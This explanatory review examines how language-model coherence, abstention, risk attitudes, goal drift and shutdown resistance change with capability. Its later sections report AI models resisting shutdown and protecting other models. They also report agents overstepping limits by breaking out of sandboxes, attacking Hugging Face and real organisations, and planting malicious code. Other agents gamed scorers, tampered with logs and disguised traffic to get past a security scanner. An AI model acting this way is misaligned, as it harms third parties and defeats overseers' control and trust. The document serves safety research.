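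Variation can also be a sign of skill. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Her moves vary a great deal, but her results over a season might vary very little. Similarly, an agent that wants something in the behaviourist sense may use a different method every time and still reach the same outcome, and the forecasts depend on how much the outcomes vary.

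### Whether stated preferences become more consistent

Error-incoherence concerns mistakes rather than the preferences that the money-pump argument is about. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They gave language models pairs of short descriptions of possible events and asked which event in each pair they preferred. They then checked whether a model's choices fitted a single scale, on which each event has an average value with some random variation around it.

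More capable models chose more decisively, and their preferences formed cycles less often. A single scale also predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. This is what one would expect from Omohundro's argument, but it doesn't show that his explanation is correct, since nobody had been exploiting the models. The more capable models may simply be better at understanding the descriptions, or at reproducing a ranking of good and bad events that is common in human writing.

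Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that minor changes in a question's format could substantially alter the values that language models expressed. Mazeika and colleagues had dealt with one such effect by presenting each pair of events in both orders and averaging the answers, so a model that always picked the first event would count as indifferent. That is a reasonable way to estimate a preference, but it removes one kind of inconsistency before measuring how much there is. A dealer who could choose the order of the options might still be able to exploit the model.

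The two sets of results are compatible. A model may rank events consistently and still make scattered mistakes on a long software repair. A stable ranking would matter more if the model also acted on it while doing another task. Researchers could test this by giving a model a long task with several ways to fail, some of which lead to events it has ranked highly. If its failures led to those events more often than chance would predict, its preferences would be affecting its behavior, even if each failure looked like an accident.

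## Whether stronger language models hold back when unsure

Researchers measure abstention in language models by asking them thousands of questions and counting how many they get right, get wrong or decline to answer. To abstain well, a model must detect when its answer is likely to be wrong and then decline to answer. Greater capability could improve how well it detects likely errors without changing how readily it declines.

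### The effects of size and training

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models within several families. Larger models, and those tuned more heavily to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Schellaert warned in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that users could not be expected to correct these errors, because they rely on the models too much and miss the mistakes.

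The models in that study are now several generations old. The researchers later collected examples of newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempting tasks that were beyond them, but anecdotes can't show how often this happened. A weak model may also avoid a question because it has misunderstood it, rather than out of caution.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One question asked how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rested on a false assumption, asked for a personal opinion or concerned something nobody knows. A model passed if it expressed doubt, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. A small language model judged the replies. It judged 88% of a human-checked sample correctly,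 so small differences between models mean little.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models abstained about equally often whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

Training for reasoning had a much larger effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop extended to maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. When the researchers deleted facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented them and gave a definite answer. Letting these models reason for longer improved their accuracy on ordinary problems, but generally left abstention the same or made it worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

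Another comparison tested models saved at successive stages of training. Imitating good answers and learning from people's preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention. This training rewards correct answers, so it provides little reward for recognising questions that have no correct answer.

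### Doubts that don't affect the answer

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. The models wrongly treated a concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. They could apparently recognise many of the concepts as invented, but still defined them when the question assumed they were real.

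If a model can already recognise doubtful questions, an instruction might be enough to make it use that ability. Kirichenko and colleagues added a general instruction describing when a model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without declining many more questions they should have answered. However, instructions don't always work. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

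Larger models seem to have better information about their own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Earlier research cited by Kirichenko and colleagues found that, with suitable prompts, larger models were better calibrated. If larger models are not also better at declining to answer when unsure, they are not making full use of this ability.

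A model that abstains often may still be bad at judging what it knows. In *PhantomBench*, the models that declined most questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so they may have been reluctant to answer in general. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions, which would make them much less useful to someone who wanted answers.

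On the same benchmark, two models with equal knowledge differed widely in caution. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of the questions accurately. Llama gave false answers to 30% and declined to answer about 31%, while Gemma gave false answers to nearly 59% and declined fewer than 3%.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a student who is 60% sure earns 0.6 points on average by answering. Leaving a blank never improves the student's average score, however unsure the student is.

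If a wrong answer instead costs *p* points, a student with confidence *c* earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *p*.

With a penalty of 3, the student who is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average by answering, so she should leave the question blank. For a penalty of *p*, answering is worthwhile only if her confidence is above *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which is 75% when *p* is 3. The table gives the average result of answering under different penalties.

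| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

The student knows the same amount whatever the penalty, and only the incentive changes how cautious she should be. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants high scores on those tests has a reason to produce a model that guesses. They propose that test instructions state the confidence needed to answer and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. (Their paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed article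 in *Nature*, makes the case again.

The 2025 paper doesn't test the explanation by training similar models under different grading rules. But the explanation fits the finding that reinforcement learning for correct answers reduced abstention, and it accounts for why a model might express doubt and then answer anyway.

Grading is only part of the explanation, because errors also arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it hasn't learned them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but grading that gives no credit for declining discourages this.

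#### When fewer blanks don't mean less caution

The exam also shows why counting blanks can be misleading. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a student is 70% sure of each of her 100 answers. She should leave them all blank. If she studies until she is 80% sure of each, she should answer them all, and she will get about 20 wrong. She now leaves fewer blanks and makes more mistakes, but she is following the same rule.

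The trend that Zhou and colleagues found could therefore have appeared even if the larger models were just as cautious as the smaller ones. Ruling this out would require knowing how confident each model was when it answered. *AbstentionBench* largely avoids the problem because its questions have no definite answer, so a more capable model should not become more confident about them.

### Abstention in the models of 2026

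In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so each wrong answer cancels out a right one. The best model at first, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 44.

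A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly, so the improvement in net scores does not show that models have become more cautious. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. A model that never refuses or gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%.

The table breaks down the responses of three strong models. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis in April 2026, and those for the other two come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version without the easiest questions. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores and are approximate.

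| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the revised test, but when it didn't get a question right, it had usually given a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but far fewer wrong. Their ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points if there is no penalty, but Carbon leads by eight if each wrong answer loses one point. If each loses three points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

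These results don't support a general rule that stronger models guess either more or less. Another strong model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%, but the lowest rate on the earlier version, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Abstaining may be easy for a very small model if it can answer so few questions that it can decline nearly all of them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also lists as a common misconception the idea that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinating.

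Caution can also fall from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, was slightly lower.

The 2024 trend has therefore not held across the 2026 models, although guessing remains common among the strongest. Which developer made a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is. But these models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

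### When an agent stops to ask

An AI agent that is unsure what to do can stop and ask its user. In many tasks this matters more than declining to answer a factual question, because a wrong guess may delete a file or waste an hour's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask.

Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on more complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty.

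Claude Code might stop for many reasons besides uncertainty, however. Anthropic used Claude to classify them:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

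Only the last reason clearly resembles restraint, and even then the agent may ask because it expects the user to object and undo its work. An agent that lacks a password can't continue, however bold it is. Offering the user a choice is often prudent because it keeps the agent from building something the user doesn't want.

A complex task also contains more decisions. An agent that asks about one decision in 20, regardless of difficulty, will ask more questions in a task with 40 decisions than in a task with five, even if it cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the results. Nearly all the sessions involved software, and privacy rules prevented the company from inspecting them by hand.

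Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Claude may be cautious because its training rewarded caution.

The study's main limitation is that it compares easy and hard tasks, not weaker and stronger models. A stronger model might ask less often because it finds the same task easier. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both changes would be expected if the agent had become more capable, but they don't show whether it had become more or less willing to ask. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same tasks, half of them with an essential detail missing, and recording how often each model asked about the missing detail and how often it asked needless questions about the complete tasks.

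### Gambles offered to language models

Whether a model abstains depends on how sure it is of its answer. Uncertainty about the facts matters less in a gamble with stated odds, so researchers can examine the model's attitude to risk more directly. Risk attitudes in these gambles also do not seem to follow a simple trend with capability.

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Later models gambled more, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did. The main change was in loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It was strong in GPT-3.5 and absent in GPT-4.1. The researchers estimated risk aversion separately and found no significant change (p = 0.074).

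The later models also chose less randomly. Random choices can look like caution, as they do in people, but the researchers' statistical model estimated randomness separately from attitudes to risk.

Other experiments found large differences between models of the same period. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o4-mini sought risk. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models chose between a sure amount and a gamble worth the same on average. Eight took the gamble 11% to 38% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini took it 57% of the time. Loss aversion was weak and inconsistent.

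None of these studies compares models that differ only in size. The closest is Dhoot and colleagues' experiment in training models to be risk-averse, in which the model's family mattered more than its size. The language of the questions can matter too. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) used GPT-4o and o1-mini to simulate real survey respondents choosing between lotteries. Both models were generally more risk-averse than the people they were simulating, GPT-4o especially, but their choices changed significantly when the questions were in Chinese instead of English. A model's choices in one language are therefore weak evidence of a general attitude to risk.

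## Tests of how firmly language models keep to a goal

Language models face no consequences for their answers when researchers ask them to choose between gambles or to describe their goals. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that larger models more often said they wished to keep their current goals. If such statements predicted behaviour, this would be evidence that goal persistence rises with capability. But models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to change. A larger model may express the wish more often because it is better at imitating such writing, without being any harder to redirect.

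### What a stated wish predicts

Models' descriptions of themselves are generally poor guides to what they do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits common in language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the self-reports and the ratings was only 0.09, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Models were best at describing how wordy they were (r = 0.40). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared each model's self-ratings with its behaviour, and for several traits higher self-ratings generally went with lower behavioural scores. Neither study tested how firmly models keep to a goal, but there is no obvious reason why models would describe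 that tendency more accurately.

A model's answers can also change with how long it reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any preference for self-preservation when it answered immediately, and became more willing to express one as it reasoned longer. It often questioned whether the preference was real or a "simulated response". None of the other models tested showed a consistent trend like this, so the change doesn't seem to be a general effect of more reasoning.

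*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model recommend whether to replace a deployed system with a new candidate, rather than asking about its motives. The model answers first as the deployed system and then as the candidate. A model that rejects small improvements as not worth the trouble should recommend keeping the old system in both roles. If it recommends whichever system it happens to be, its own position is affecting its advice. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2% better. This is better evidence than a stated wish to avoid replacement, although a model that favors itself in a recommendation may still do nothing to prevent its replacement.

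### Whether models use the abilities they have

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested how eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic pursued an assigned goal. They used the score described earlier, which compares a model's result with the best result its abilities allow.

Besides building the tallest tower from blocks of unknown height, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements each model could think of, how accurately it calculated their heights, and how well it picked the best one. As with the tallest tower, they used the model's errors on these tests to estimate the best result it could achieve.

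In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the software randomly changed 20% of its actions and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, so the model had to measure the blocks before planning and building the towers.

Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

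Goal-directedness was not strongly related to capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but when they also had to choose the arrangement, they did no better than the other models. Their greater skill lowered their goal-directedness scores because the researchers expected more of them. However, the two most goal-directed models were among the newest, and eight models are too few to show whether training or general ability made them more goal-directed. The researchers also left out runs that took too many steps, which happened mostly with smaller models, and could not reliably test models trained to reason at length.

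The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The more goal-directed ones were also more likely to rebuild a tower after it fell, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. Prompts had a smaller effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but did not bring it close to its predicted best. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

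Some of the shortfall may come from other goals. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model might stop measuring early because it is pursuing speed as well as height. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that objects that looked like goals but were unrelated to the task could also distract an agent.

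### Drifting away from an assigned goal

The block tasks were short, and nobody tried to persuade the models to abandon them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long task. Each model managed investments for a fictional firm, with a goal such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different stocks. During the simulation, the model received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

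The drift score is how far the share of its available money that a model invested in line with its goal fell under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

The more capable models drifted further when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any other messages) simply told them to maximise profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to reduce emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A prompt that called the goal the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift, and the relative reduction was larger in the more capable models.

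A model that drifted in the profit task, for example by moving its money after reading about polluted groundwater, may have been persisting in a goal from its training. Messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. The researchers could not tell whether the models preferred reducing emissions or whether the messages in favour of it were just more persuasive.

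#### Returning to a goal after a detour

In another version, the model had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to its main goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model, did best. It returned to its main goal even after 64 simulated quarters of seeking profit, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. All the models were worse at selling the stocks they had bought while seeking profit than at choosing new ones, so they drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly.

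This test resembles the A-not-B task, in which an animal has to stop searching where it previously found food. Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When they replaced the record of the detour with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The evidence is suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, copying earlier actions makes a model look persistent while its goal stays the same and unreliable when the goal changes.

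The researchers also asked the models to state their goals at the end. Models that had drifted further were more likely to state the wrong goal. Self-reports may have been more accurate here than in Contreras's study because the models could read the record of what they had just done.

#### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. This suggests progress, but the prompt was even more explicit than the earlier study's strong prompt, which had already prevented most drift under pressure in older models.

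Each model then took over an investment record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. Several models that had been reliable on their own continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the investment tests.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would switch to a new goal. After the model had sought profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without sending a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept seeking profit. With reasoning turned on, Claude usually switched. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Continuing to seek profit doesn't necessarily show persistence, because the model may have missed the new instruction.

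Reasoning is the closest equivalent in these tests to making one agent more capable. With reasoning, Claude held less firmly to its old goal and was more responsive to its current instructions. In a simulated emergency room, however, Claude drifted under pressure only when it used reasoning.

The emergency-room task also shows why keeping to a goal is different from restraint. The models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while hospital staff urged them to treat the sickest first and critical patients sometimes died. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, which counts as low drift, although many people would rather they had objected.

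Models also differ in whose instructions they follow. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user then asked for lower emissions, the GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Which one a model followed did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. A more capable model that follows the latest request may seem less persistent than one that follows its original instructions, even if both are doing what their developers intended.

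### Orders to shut down

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

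At this stage, the models had an unfinished task and nobody had told them to accept the shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling it to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate to 67%, and saying that the instruction took priority over any other lowered it to 2%. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt instead, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials, compared with about 93% without one.

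A more capable model may be more likely to notice that shutting down will prevent it from finishing its task. That could explain why the strongest models resisted most when they weren't told to comply. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved very differently once they were told to, so capability alone can't explain how readily a model complies. Their developers trained them differently, and Palisade suggested that the final stages of training might contribute to resistance, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*.

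#### Ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a simpler explanation. The user has asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from doing so, and the model doesn't know which request matters more. The researchers rebuilt Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

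| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Palisade counted only successful resistance, whereas Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. The low figure in the first row therefore does not mean that Gemini prevented the shutdown 93% of the time.

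With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never resisted in 500 trials each. Resistance could still occur at a very low rate, since observing none in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The last row is the best evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, because a model with such a desire would have a reason to resist even after finishing its work.

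Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance to shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade considered ambiguity a possible cause but thought it "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's instructions in its own version of the test and found them less effective than the ones it had written. Its researchers concluded that the models were too sensitive to wording for the test to show whether they also had a mild preference for staying on.

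That conclusion is convincing for the three models Google DeepMind tested, but they did not include Grok 4, which resisted most often. Ambiguous wording doesn't easily explain why moving an instruction to the system prompt raised Grok's resistance from 72% to 97%. Grok may have given the user's maths task priority over the system prompt, as the Gemini models did with the user's investment goal. This would still be a failure to follow instructions, but it would not require any concern for survival.

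The two sides also disagree about what ambiguity would show. A critic of Google DeepMind's post argued that the models had recognised that staying on would help them finish the task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental goals, and that explicit instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model might avoid shutdown to finish a particular task without having any general tendency to preserve itself. The critic saw no need for a separate tendency, because a model that reasoned further would realise that staying on helps with many tasks. Both accounts fit the results. They predict different behaviour only when instructions don't cover the situation or when a model values another goal more than obedience, and this test included neither case.

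The maths problems also involved no serious harm. Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, including in 89% of the trials in which it had been warned in advance and still failed to comply. Thorstad adds that a single task is a weak basis for predicting what models would do in a catastrophe.

#### Other tests of self-preservation

More recent experiments have not settled how much wording matters. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz said they used no such language in tests where one model could protect another from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash protected the other model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a good working history.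 Protecting another model differs from persisting in an assigned task, but the result suggests that emphatic instructions aren't the only cause of resistance.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two other experiments on self-preservation and judged the evidence weak, because both put models in artificial crises and emphasised the models' goals. In one, the model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful. The review notes that neither experiment tested for less obvious behaviour over longer periods, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

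Training can change what a model protects even if nobody trains it to resist anything. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what they are, such as "I am my parameters", without mentioning preferences or actions. A model trained to identify with its parameters rejected proposals to delete them 45 percentage points more often than the original model did. The increase was 52 points for models trained to identify with a single running copy, but only 8 points for those trained to identify with their goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the trained models became less likely to reject changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so the training did not make them more protective in general.

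## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

The shutdown experiments deliberately gave models an instruction that conflicted with their task. During 2026, AI agents also exceeded their limits in ordinary research work and in tests of hacking skill, which were not designed to study obedience. These incidents are more realistic than the experiments because the agents worked for hours or days with real tools. They are also harder to interpret, because the agents' instructions were often incomplete and nobody had planned to compare models.

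### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the most direct comparison with earlier models. It concerns a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical restriction, but the new model often looked for a way round it.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants publish theirs on a public website. The model followed the contest's rules. When its sandbox blocked the website, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

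The conflicting instructions could explain why the model thought it should publish, much as ambiguous wording explained many of the shutdown results, but they don't explain why it treated the sandbox as an obstacle. OpenAI attributes the difference from earlier models to persistence. Skill probably mattered too, because a model that can't find a way to succeed has good reason to stop, however it interprets the rule.

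In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked only one action at a time.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, trained it further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Part of the problem was a lack of ability, because the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer, so greater capability made it safer, as with Bostrom's driverless trucks. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, although the new monitor may partly explain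 this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, was mainly responsible.

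Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote in his summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

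Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The distinction matters because agents that already have a cheat, and attack another company to learn how to get it accepted, seem to be pursuing the score more than the task. This is close to what Christiano expected of systems that earn high reward in many situations. The evidence about motive is imperfect because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

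The agents were persistent but also careful in some respects. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while mapping out what it could do. This looks like prudence rather than restraint, since an intruder has reason to be careful even if it has no concern for the owner.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. At least one of the others saw what was happening, judged it malicious and refused to join, which looks like restraint. But many of the roughly 500 non-participants may never have come across the plan, so they should not all be counted as restrained.

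### Attacks on real targets during hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

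| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not independent decisions. The other five models had about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in one run out of ten would have a 39% chance of not overstepping in any of nine runs.

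In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software and invented identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It noticed that it might be caught and changed its method while pursuing the same aim. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

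In its own records, Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

The worst of these also involved Mythos 5. It published malicious software in a public library, and 15 systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its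 answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So it showed some restraint but did not check whether it was authorised.

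An internal model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack as soon as it identified its environment as real. It probably stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Unlike Mythos 5, it acknowledged afterwards that its reasoning had been biased.

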